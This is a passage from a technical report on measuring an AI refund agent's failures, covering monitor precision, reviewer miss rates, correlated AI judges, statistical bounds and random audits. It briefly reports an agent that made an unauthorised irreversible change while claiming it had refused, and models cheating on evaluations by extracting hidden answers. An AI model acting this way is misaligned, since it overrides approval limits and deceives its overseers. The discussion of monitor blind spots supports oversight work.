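| 1% | 75 | 198 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 7.5 | about 200 | about 4% |

At a 0.1% failure rate, reviewers open about 28 flagged runs to find one failure. To keep precision at 61%, the shop would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.05%. Improving the catch rate would help much less, because even a monitor that caught every failure would flag 10 failures and about 200 good runs in every 10,000.

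A flag can be worth reviewing even if it is probably a false alarm. If a silent failure costs $200 and a flag has a 3.6% chance of being real, reviewing it saves about $7.20 on average, provided the reviewer catches every real failure. That is more than the $5 cost of the review. If the reviewer misses half of the real failures, the average saving drops to about $3.60 and the review loses money. The rarer the failures, the more the result depends on the reviewer's accuracy.

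Naagarajan and Streif's best combination of signals caught 63% of failures while flagging 10% of good runs. They calculate that 25% of flagged runs would be real failures if 5% of all runs failed, and 6% would be if 1% of all runs failed. They recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace human review.

### How well people review an agent's work

Many operators depend on people to find what automatic checks miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Recent experiments suggest that people often miss errors that have no obvious signs.

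Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had a defect that the supplied tests caught in two, and had a silent defect that those tests missed in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

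Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a run is good. Time spent was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

Most of the misses happened despite some review. Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases involved a targeted check that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those the participant misread the result. One task required a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should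 be zero.

People fixed more silent defects after seeing their results, rising from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the next three. They did about as much checking but chose better checks. Practice may explain some of the gain. The share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it is a concern for a refund reviewer who may approve many good runs between failures.

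Better displays of an agent's work have not yet stopped reviewers from accepting wrong answers. In one study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a large technology company reviewed answers from an agent that searched the web. When the answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

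A follow-up with 12 other people compared the agent's ordinary display with a new one built around the checklist. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Their average confidence in those mistaken judgments was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary display and 4.8 with the new one. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick.

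Rarity makes human review harder, as well as making flags less precise. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling data missed a larger share of the cases they were looking for when those cases were rarer. In one condition where 10% of items were positive, individuals missed more than half of the positives. At the refund shop, 61% of flagged runs are failures, but only about 1% of unflagged runs are, so a reviewer sampling the unflagged runs would be looking for failures much rarer than the positives in that experiment.

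Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote doesn't always reduce missed failures. If three reviewers each miss 30% of failures independently, the majority misses about 22%, but if each misses 55%, the majority misses about 57%. In the labelling study, more judgments likewise reduced misses in most conditions, but not in the one where individuals missed over half. The shop could instead investigate any run that at least one reviewer flags, but this would produce more false alarms.

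Even careful reviewers find different problems. In the ordering-agent study, two people independently labelled 80 conversations. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9. Both marked the same 8, and they disagreed on another 8. Zhang and colleagues report that 7 of those disagreements were real defects that one person had missed. A single reviewer's count is therefore likely to be too low, including the count of 23 defects they used to evaluate the gate.

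*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial verification tasks, and that studies of real work are only beginning. A refund reviewer with the payment record open may do better than someone checking unfamiliar code, or may do worse after reading two hundred conversations that day. If the shop's reviewers dismissed half of the 300 correctly flagged failures as false alarms, the monthly gain would fall from $36,000 to less than $7,000.

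*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and should supervise agents while they work. For refunds, that could mean approving large payments before they go out. But a reviewer who would accept a plausible but incorrect refund afterwards may well approve it beforehand, unless the approval screen also shows evidence that the agent did not supply.

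### Checkers with the same blind spots as the agent

A checker can repeat the agent's mistake for two reasons. First, it may use the same model, or one trained on similar data, and so misunderstand the same things. If the refund agent wrongly reads a returns policy as covering sale items, a judge built on the same model may do the same and approve the refund. Second, the checker may rely on the same evidence. If the order system lists the wrong price, a completely different model or a person who uses that price will also accept the $89 refund.

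Using another company's model reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or architecture, but also when they were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors, even after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Neither paper measured how often judges miss agents' failures, but both give reason to doubt that a stronger judge from another company makes errors independent of the agent's.

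A judge can also favour an agent's work because the two models are similar. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites research in which models favoured outputs from related models even when people rated the alternatives equally good. It also notes that a panel of judges can't expose an error that all its members endorse.

Suppose the refund shop uses two judges, each of which misses 25% of the 400 monthly failures, and investigates a run if either flags it. If their misses are independent, both judges miss the same failure about 6% of the time, which leaves 25 silent failures a month. Now suppose that both judges always miss the same 60 failures (15%), and that their other misses are independent. Adding the second judge then reduces silent failures from 100 to about 65 (16%), rather than to 25. It would probably still pay for itself, but a third and fourth judge with the same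 blind spot could not reduce silent failures below 60.

Adding a different kind of check can catch more failures than adding another AI judge. In Dubey's tests, the AI judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted content entered the run. A detector that tracked the agent's behaviour caught all of the corrupted-content cases in the same set of runs. To catch wrong prices, the refund shop would do better to compare each refund with the original card payment than to have a second model read the same transcript.

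## Measuring the failures that surface

A monitor that combines different kinds of checks gives the shop more confirmed failures to count, but the shop also needs the number of runs to turn that count into a rate. Pan and colleagues point out that operators rarely record how much an AI system was used, whether in hours, tasks or tool calls, so their incident counts are not rates. The refund agent's 300 confirmed failures in 10,000 runs give a surfaced failure rate of 3%. That rate leaves out silent failures, which the shop can bound only with a random audit.

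### From a count to an upper bound

A small sample can make an agent look better than it is. Suppose the shop tries the agent on 200 refunds and reviewers confirm 3 failures, or 1.5%. An agent with a true surfaced failure rate of 3% would show 3 or fewer failures in about one in seven samples of this size. The shop should therefore compare its limit with the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at that confidence level.

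For k confirmed failures in n independent runs, the exact binomial upper bound u is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways i failures can fall among n runs. If the true rate were above u, seeing this few failures would be even less likely. For 3 failures in 200 runs, u is about 3.8%, and for the full month's 300 failures in 10,000 runs, it is about 3.3%.

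With no failures, the sum has only one term, so (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05 and u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the approximation is called the rule of three. After 100 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be 3%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure | Time for the clean runs at the refund agent's pace |
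|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | About 4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | Just under a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 9 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 3 months |

A test that allows no failures will reject many good agents. The refund agent's surfaced failure rate of 3% is well within a 5% limit, but the agent would complete 59 runs without a surfaced failure only about 17% of the time. In a test of 1,000 runs, the shop could allow up to 38 surfaced failures and still rule out a 5% rate, and the same agent would pass more than 90% of the time.

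### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

By the rule of three, it would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophe to show that an aircraft system meets aviation's limit of one per billion flight hours. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a tester would wait to see one failure. Their example is a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours. On average, the tester would wait 1.14 million years when running one copy of the computer and 114 years when running 10,000 at once.

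Fixing bugs during the test doesn't shorten the test enough. A reliability growth model fits a trend to a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolates. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Butler and Finelli estimated that the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

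Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from a different starting point. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a system should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it survives another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another thousand without one, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. If the refund agent ran for a month without a failure, it would have only a 50% chance of doing so for a second month.

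Other evidence, such as the developer's record, can make an observer more confident, but less than one might hope. If a development method has produced ten successful systems in ten attempts, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will succeed. To justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours after a short test, the observer would have to believe almost the whole claim before the test. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 itself says that such reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

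Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years instead of over a million. A developer can also test an AI agent faster than it would normally run, by simulating thousands of tasks in parallel, but the number of runs required can make this expensive. The shop's limit for each way of leaking its database was one in 120 million runs, which would require 360 million clean runs. These would take 3,000 years at the agent's normal pace, or cost $180 million in simulation at $0.50 each.

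Cheaper computing will reduce that bill, but in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their 20-year retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test environment behaves like the real one and whether the program that marks the results is correct. In a simulated refund, both the customer and the marking are artificial, so a hundred million clean runs could all share the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini also say that others wrongly credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They think the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the developer can afford.

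### Repeated runs of the same task

The binomial bound assumes that each run is an independent piece of evidence. Test designers often repeat tasks because writing new ones is expensive, but an agent that has just failed a task is more likely to fail it again. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. It is 0 if one result says nothing about the other, and 1 if every run of a task ends the same way. With T tasks run m times each, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average is:

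n_eff = Tm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, 100 tasks run ten times each are worth 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182, independent runs. If none of the 1,000 runs failed, the rule of three would suggest an upper bound of 0.3%, but 182 independent runs support a bound of only about 1.6%. More repeats would barely help, because even unlimited repeats of the 100 tasks would never be worth more than 100 / 0.5 = 200 independent runs, whereas 1,000 different tasks run once each would count as 1,000. If no run fails, the tester also can't estimate ρ from the results and has to take it from other data.

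A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, runs each of its software tasks six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each run of the mixed tasks, and its results on the others were certain, the correlation between runs of the same task would be about 0.67, and six runs would give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

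In live use, every refund involves a different order, but failures can still cluster because one wrong price might cause forty of them in an afternoon. The refund agent averages 10 confirmed failures a day. If they were independent, the variance of the daily count would be close to 10. If the variance is 40 instead, the standard error doubles and the upper bound on the month's rate rises from 3.3% to about 3.6%. Pan and colleagues recommend this kind of correction for field records.

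### Two agents with the same average

Correlation also affects what an operator can do about failures. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. The consistent agent fails on the same tenth of tasks every time, while the erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing any task on any run.

| | Consistent agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen task | 90% | 43% |
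| Success if the agent retries once after a failure | 90% | 99% |
| Independent runs that 100 tasks run ten times are worth | 100 | 1,000 |

Neither agent meets a 5% limit on failures. But if the operator can recognise the tasks that the consistent agent fails, the operator can give those tasks to people and let the agent handle the rest under a much stricter limit. Without that sorting, the agent's failure rate doubles from 10% to 20% if the tasks it fails grow from a tenth of the work to a fifth.

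The erratic agent has no bad tasks to exclude, so it has to meet the limit on every task. A retry would help if the monitor caught the failure and nothing irreversible had happened. If the same job has to succeed every time, the limit should apply to the whole series of runs. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, the erratic agent would have to fail in no more than about 1.3% of runs.

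An operator needs both an agent's average score and its score for repeated success, because neither alone can show which kind of agent it is. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. The model's average over single attempts could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once.

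### The Princeton reliability study

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues measured several of these properties separately. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. They ran each task five times and calculated 12 metrics in four groups:

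- Consistency has four metrics, covering whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and consume similar resources.
- Robustness has three, covering tool faults, changes in data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability has three, which test whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and how well it does on both together.
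- Safety has two, the share of runs without a violation and the severity of the violations that occur.

The overall score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, where an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

For each task, outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. The metric averages this over tasks. The consistent agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the metric is useful only alongside the failure rate. Using five runs per task also inflates the score. An agent that succeeded at random half of the time should score 0 but would average 0.2.

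Outcome consistency was low across all 15 models, so agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models still worked well when tools failed or formats changed, but many were sensitive to rewording. A refund agent could therefore handle a payment timeout correctly and still fail because a customer wrote "I want my money back" instead of "refund".

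Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA, even as accuracy rose. The models' stated confidence moved closer to their success rates, but on GAIA it became no better at separating successes from failures. Newer models broke fewer safety rules on tau-bench. Across all models, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

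Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 tau-bench tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, running 26 tasks five times each provides about as much information as 43 independent runs. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 7%. The researchers also tested only one agent design per benchmark, so a different design around the same model could be more or less reliable.

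### How failure rates depend on task length

METR's time horizons show how strongly success depends on the length of a task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. For each model, METR fits a curve to its success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at about 14.5 hours for a 50% success rate and just over one hour for 80%, which is shorter by a factor of about 14. If the agent had failed at a steady rate per hour of work, the 80% horizon would have been about 4.7 hours. The larger drop suggests that many tasks, including some short ones, are hard for reasons other than length.

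The same curve, extended to the refund agent's 96% success rate, would give a horizon of about two minutes, though that number is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The curve is also uncertain for long tasks. METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or longer. The Opus figures are approximate because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026. The result can also depend on what counts as a success. In June, METR (2026) found that its measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

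In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Success rates in real work can be much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both figures had at least doubled since March. Success varied more by kind of work than between these two task lengths. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

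Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them, whereas office work often depends on background knowledge. The two sets of tasks differ in too many ways to measure the gap exactly, but an operator would be unwise to estimate its own failure rate from a benchmark time horizon.

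The shop should instead calculate a separate rate for each kind of refund. Suppose 80% of refunds are simple, with a surfaced failure rate of 1.5%, and 20% are complicated, with a rate of 9%. The average is 3%. If complicated refunds rose to 40% after a holiday sale, the average would rise to 4.5% even though the agent hadn't changed.

### Late confirmations and repeated looks

The failure rate for the most recent runs usually looks too low because reviewers haven't finished checking them. The refund agent has about 69 surfaced failures among a week's 2,300 runs, a rate of 3%. If reviewers have confirmed only half of them by the following Monday, the rate appears to be 1.5%. The shop can correct for this by dividing the count by the share of failures that reviewers normally confirm by then. But if reviewers fall behind and confirm only 35%, the corrected rate will be 2.1%, which is still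 too low. Waiting until nearly all reviews are complete is safer, though it delays any warning.

Checking the data repeatedly causes a different error. If the agent's true rate is exactly at the shop's limit, a single test at 95% confidence would wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time. If the shop runs ten tests on separate batches and launches after the first pass, the chance of wrongly launching can reach 40%. Checking one growing batch ten times raises the risk less, because the checks share data, but the risk still exceeds 5%.

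A sequential test lets the shop check its results after every run. Suppose the shop expects a surfaced failure rate of about 3% and wants to show that the rate is below 5%. It keeps a score that starts at 1. After each run without a surfaced failure, it multiplies the score by 0.97 / 0.95, or about 1.02. After each failure, it multiplies by 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.97 / 0.95) + 0.05 × 0.6 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average, and at higher rates it shrinks on average. If the true rate is 5% or higher, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. The shop can stop as soon as the score reaches 20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

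This freedom requires some extra runs. An agent with no failures needs 144 runs to reach 20, compared with 59 in a test with a single planned look. An agent with a true failure rate of 3% needs about 610 runs on average, or two days of refunds.

To detect an agent getting worse, the shop can reverse the multipliers, so that failures raise the score, and reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Without the reset, a long good period would push the score so low that a later problem would take weeks to show. Because of the resets, a false alarm will eventually happen. If the alarm goes off at a score of 10,000, false alarms will be at least 10,000 runs, or one month, apart on average. A rise in the surfaced failure rate from 3% to 5% would then trigger the alarm after about 1,600 runs, or five days. Both tests assume independent runs, so the shop should count forty failures from one wrong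 price as a single event. Otherwise, one incident may trigger the alarm.

### Starting again after an update

When an agent's model changes, earlier evidence about the agent no longer applies, so the count of clean runs starts again at zero. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same rule to repairs of ordinary software, even though a typical repair changes far less than replacing a language model does. A bad fix could do any amount of harm, and the only direct evidence that a fix is sound is a long period of use afterwards.

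The shop can still use the old record to compare the two versions, by replaying 500 past refunds through both in a test copy of its systems. Suppose 4 refunds fail only with the old version and 15 fail only with the new one. If the versions were equally good, a split this bad or worse for the new one would happen about 1% of the time, so the shop should delay the update. A more even split would be reassuring, but a test of 500 refunds could still miss a rare new failure.

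The frequency of updates therefore limits how low a failure rate an operator can demonstrate. If the model changes every two months, the refund agent completes 20,000 runs between updates, and even with no surfaced failures, the operator can't establish a surfaced failure rate below about 0.015%. An operator that needs stronger evidence has to keep each version longer or else limit the damage a failure can do.

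## Bounding silent failures by random audit

A refund agent could pass every test of its surfaced failure rate and still lose the shop money through silent failures. Auditing a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm can put an upper bound on the rate of these failures, which more data from the monitor can't do.

### Why the monitor's output can't reveal what it misses

A monitor's flags mix real failures with false alarms. With failure rate p, catch rate r and false-alarm rate f:

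flagged share = pr + (1 − p)f

The shop can see that the monitor flagged 4.92% of runs, but it doesn't know p, r or f. Even if it knew that f was 2%, very different agents would produce the same flagged share.

| Catch rate | Failure rate that gives 4.92% flagged | Silent failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 6.1% | 3% |
| 25% | 12.7% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 36.5% | 33% |

The shop gains $36,000 a month if the catch rate is 75% and loses about $134,000 if it is 25%, but the dashboard shows the same number of flags in both cases.

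Reviewing the flagged runs helps only a little. The 300 confirmed failures fix pr at 3%, but the silent failure rate is 3% × (1 − r) / r, which still depends on the unknown catch rate r. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation for AI judges and estimates its unknowns with help from a small set of human-labelled outputs.

A monitor that flags nothing is even less informative. The gate for the ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that, without independent human data, this result put no limit on the true defect rate.

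*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) applies a standard statistical argument to this problem. Suppose an update to an agent is safe in one world and harmful in another, but the operator has identical records in both. Any rule that decides from those records alone will launch the update equally often in both worlds. If the rule declines to decide 20% of the time, it launches or blocks the update the other 80%. Launching is wrong in the harmful world and blocking is wrong in the safe one, so in at least one world the rule is wrong at least 40% of the time. Behera and Payal built 272 simulated pairs of this kind, and each of the nine decision rules they tried made the same choices in both halves of every pair. The simulations don't show how often real operators face such a pair, but the refund shop faces one whenever it judges its agent by flags alone.

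### Auditing a sample of unflagged runs

The remedy is to audit runs that the monitor didn't flag. Once the detection deadline has passed, the shop lists all of these runs, selects some with random numbers, and compares each with records that the agent didn't write. For a refund, those could be the payment company's record, the customer's original card payment, the identity check log and the emails sent.

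*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) shows why the record has to be independent. Khurdi tested nine models as agents in simulated customer-service and IT databases. After each run, a program compared the whole database with its starting state to find irreversible changes the agent had no authority to make. One task required the agent to stop until a committee had approved a change. One family of models made the change anyway while declaring that it had refused, so an auditor who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

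The binomial bound for surfaced failures also works for silent ones, with audited runs in place of all runs. It bounds the silent failure rate among unflagged runs, so the shop multiplies it by 0.9508, the fraction of runs that were unflagged, to get a bound for all runs.

| Audited runs with no failures | Upper bound among unflagged runs | As a share of all runs | Most silent failures in a month | Lowest catch rate that fits |
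|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 4.8% | 475 | 39% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.95% | 95 | 76% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.095% | About 10 | 97% |

At $5 each, the cost of an ordinary review, 299 audits would cost about $1,500 and 2,995 would cost about $15,000. A thorough audit would take longer than a review, so these are minimum costs. The shop could spread the 2,995 audits over ten months, but only if the agent stayed the same throughout.

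An audit of 299 of the refund agent's unflagged runs would probably find some silent failures. About 1.05% of unflagged runs fail silently, so the audit would find three on average, with only a 4% chance of finding none. If the shop found three, its best estimate would be 95 silent failures a month, with an upper bound of about 245. Even at 245, the agent would net about $7,000 a month before the cost of the audit. The shop could therefore conclude that the agent is worth running, although the catch rate could still be as low as 55%.

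If the sample is a large part of the total, the bound for that month is tighter. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026), which covers checking software that searches electronic health records (EHRs), gives an exact formula. For 2,995 clean audits out of 9,508 unflagged runs, the formula gives an upper bound of 7 silent failures at 95% confidence, instead of 10. This bound applies only to the month just audited, so the shop should use the wider one for the agent's future performance.

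### How often good agents fail the test

As with surfaced failures, a test that allows no failures rejects many good agents. If 0.5% of an agent's unflagged runs are silent failures, the agent has only a 22% chance of passing the 299-run test for a 1% limit. The table shows how its chances improve under the same limit when the test uses a larger sample and allows some failures.

| Runs audited | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
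|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 775 | 3 | 46% | 99% |
| 1,950 | 12 | 81% | Almost 100% |

An agent that fails the test may still have an acceptable failure rate. If the shop finds one failure in 299 runs, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, but the true rate could still be well below 1%. Animal-health authorities use the same kind of sample to show that a disease is rare, and *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* warns that one positive result does not show that the disease's prevalence is above the chosen threshold.

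Auditing another 174 runs and then applying the 473-run test, which allows one failure, would test the earlier runs twice. If the agent's true failure rate were exactly 1%, this would raise its chance of wrongly passing from 5% to about 7.6%. The shop should therefore choose the sample size in advance or use a sequential test.

### Attribute sampling in financial audits

Financial auditors have long used samples like these to check whether a company follows its own controls, such as requiring a manager to approve each payment. In attribute sampling, the auditor selects transactions at random and counts how many deviate from the control, regardless of the amounts involved. Under the US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026), the auditor first defines a deviation and then chooses a tolerable rate of deviation, the highest rate that would leave the auditor's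 view of the control unchanged.

For a tolerable rate of 5%, GAO's table at 90% confidence allows no deviations in 45 items, one in 78, two in 105, three in 132 or four in 158. When auditors test whether transactions comply with the law, they need only 32 clean items if the organisation's controls are effective, and 58 if they are not. The refund shop can't justify the smaller sample by assuming that its monitor works, because the audit is supposed to test that.

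If GAO's auditors find too many deviations, they generally have to consult a sampling specialist before adding items to the sample, and they may not simply read the new result from the same table. They also have to investigate the cause of each deviation, since one caused by a new employee needs a different response from one caused by a seasonal rush.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees audits of US listed companies. Its standard *AS 2315* suggests a tolerable deviation rate of 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests provide some of the assurance. Finding no deviations in 60 items can support a rate below 5%, but finding two or more suggests an unacceptably high risk that the rate is above 5%.

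A 5% limit would be far too loose for the refund agent. It would allow 475 silent failures a month, which would cost $95,000, more than the $60,000 in savings. Financial auditors can accept a 5% limit partly because they also examine the accounts directly, and partly because a deviation often does no damage. For example, a payment without a recorded approval may still be correct. The shop's audit counts actual failures, which cost an average of $200 each.

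### When auditors make mistakes or records are missing

A clean audit is weaker evidence if auditors overlook failures. If they recognise a share s of the failures they examine, the true upper bound is the calculated bound divided by s.

| Share of failures auditors recognise | Upper bound after 299 clean audits | Clean audits needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 299 |
| 80% | 1.25% | 373 |
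| 50% | 2% | 598 |
| 39% | 2.6% | 767 |

The 39% is the share of silent defects that participants fixed in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Auditors with a payment record should do better, but the shop has to test them on realistic failures to find out how much better. Failures in unflagged runs have already got past one monitor, so they may be harder to recognise than those in a training exercise.

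A blood test for lumpy skin disease detected 83% of infections in experiments but only 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later field trials found 75% to 80%. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* assumes 80% in its plan to survey 106 cattle herds and show that fewer than 3.5% are infected. If the test detected only 59% of infections, the same survey with no positive results would support a bound of only about 4.7%.

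Auditors can also mistake good runs for failures. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* considers a test for tapeworm infection that wrongly gives a positive result for 4% of uninfected people. With a sample of 100, a region with no infections would be declared clear only 8.7% of the time. If the shop's auditors wrongly failed just 1% of good runs, an agent with no silent failures would pass the 299-run test only 5% of the time. The shop can recheck every apparent failure, since there will be only a handful.

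A fixed checklist can hide failures too. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined automatic rules for classifying how agents behave when something goes wrong. The rules had no category for one behaviour that accounted for 10% to 85% of the classifiable fault events. Auditors should therefore be able to record problems that aren't on the checklist.

Some runs can't be checked because their records are missing. GAO and PCAOB tell auditors to count such items as deviations if they can't check them another way. If the shop lacked records for 5 of its 299 audited runs and found no failures in the rest, its upper bound would be about 3.5% instead of 1%. This is harsh, but dropping the five runs could mislead if the agent is more likely to lose records when it fails. Behera and Payal's method for monitoring an update likewise assumes that missing outcomes are unrelated to harm.

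If no independent record exists, an audit can bound only the failures that are visible in the agent's own transcript. Even a much larger sample wouldn't reveal a wrong price that came from the order system. The shop could create an independent record by asking a random sample of customers what they paid and received, or by having an employee work out some refunds from the original receipts. Even then, the audit couldn't prove that there were no failures. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that proving a population free of infection would require a perfect test of every individual.

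### Why auditing only flagged runs misleads

Operators often check the flagged runs and few of the others. This causes partial verification bias, which *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes in medicine. Patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive follow-up test, so the results under-represent the cases that the first test missed.

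Suppose the refund shop checks all 492 flagged runs and 299 of the 9,508 unflagged ones, and finds 300 failures in the first group and 3 in the second. Each audited unflagged run represents about 32 unflagged runs (9,508 / 299 = 31.8), so the 3 failures represent about 95. The estimated catch rate is therefore 300 / 395, or 76%. Using the raw counts without this weighting would overstate it as 300 / 303, or 99%.

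Tang and colleagues measured the same bias in simulations of 162 combinations of disease frequency, test accuracy and sample size. Ignoring the unequal checking raised the estimated catch rate by an average of 13 percentage points, and weighting the results removed nearly all that error.

They also tried their method on software for detecting the return of breast cancer. Clinical reviewers had read every patient's chart, so the researchers knew the software caught 63% of recurrences within three years. They then repeatedly drew samples of 125 unflagged patients to estimate that figure. Weighting corrects the bias, but with samples this small the estimates still varied widely, with 95% falling between 45% and 87%.

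### Choosing riskier runs more often

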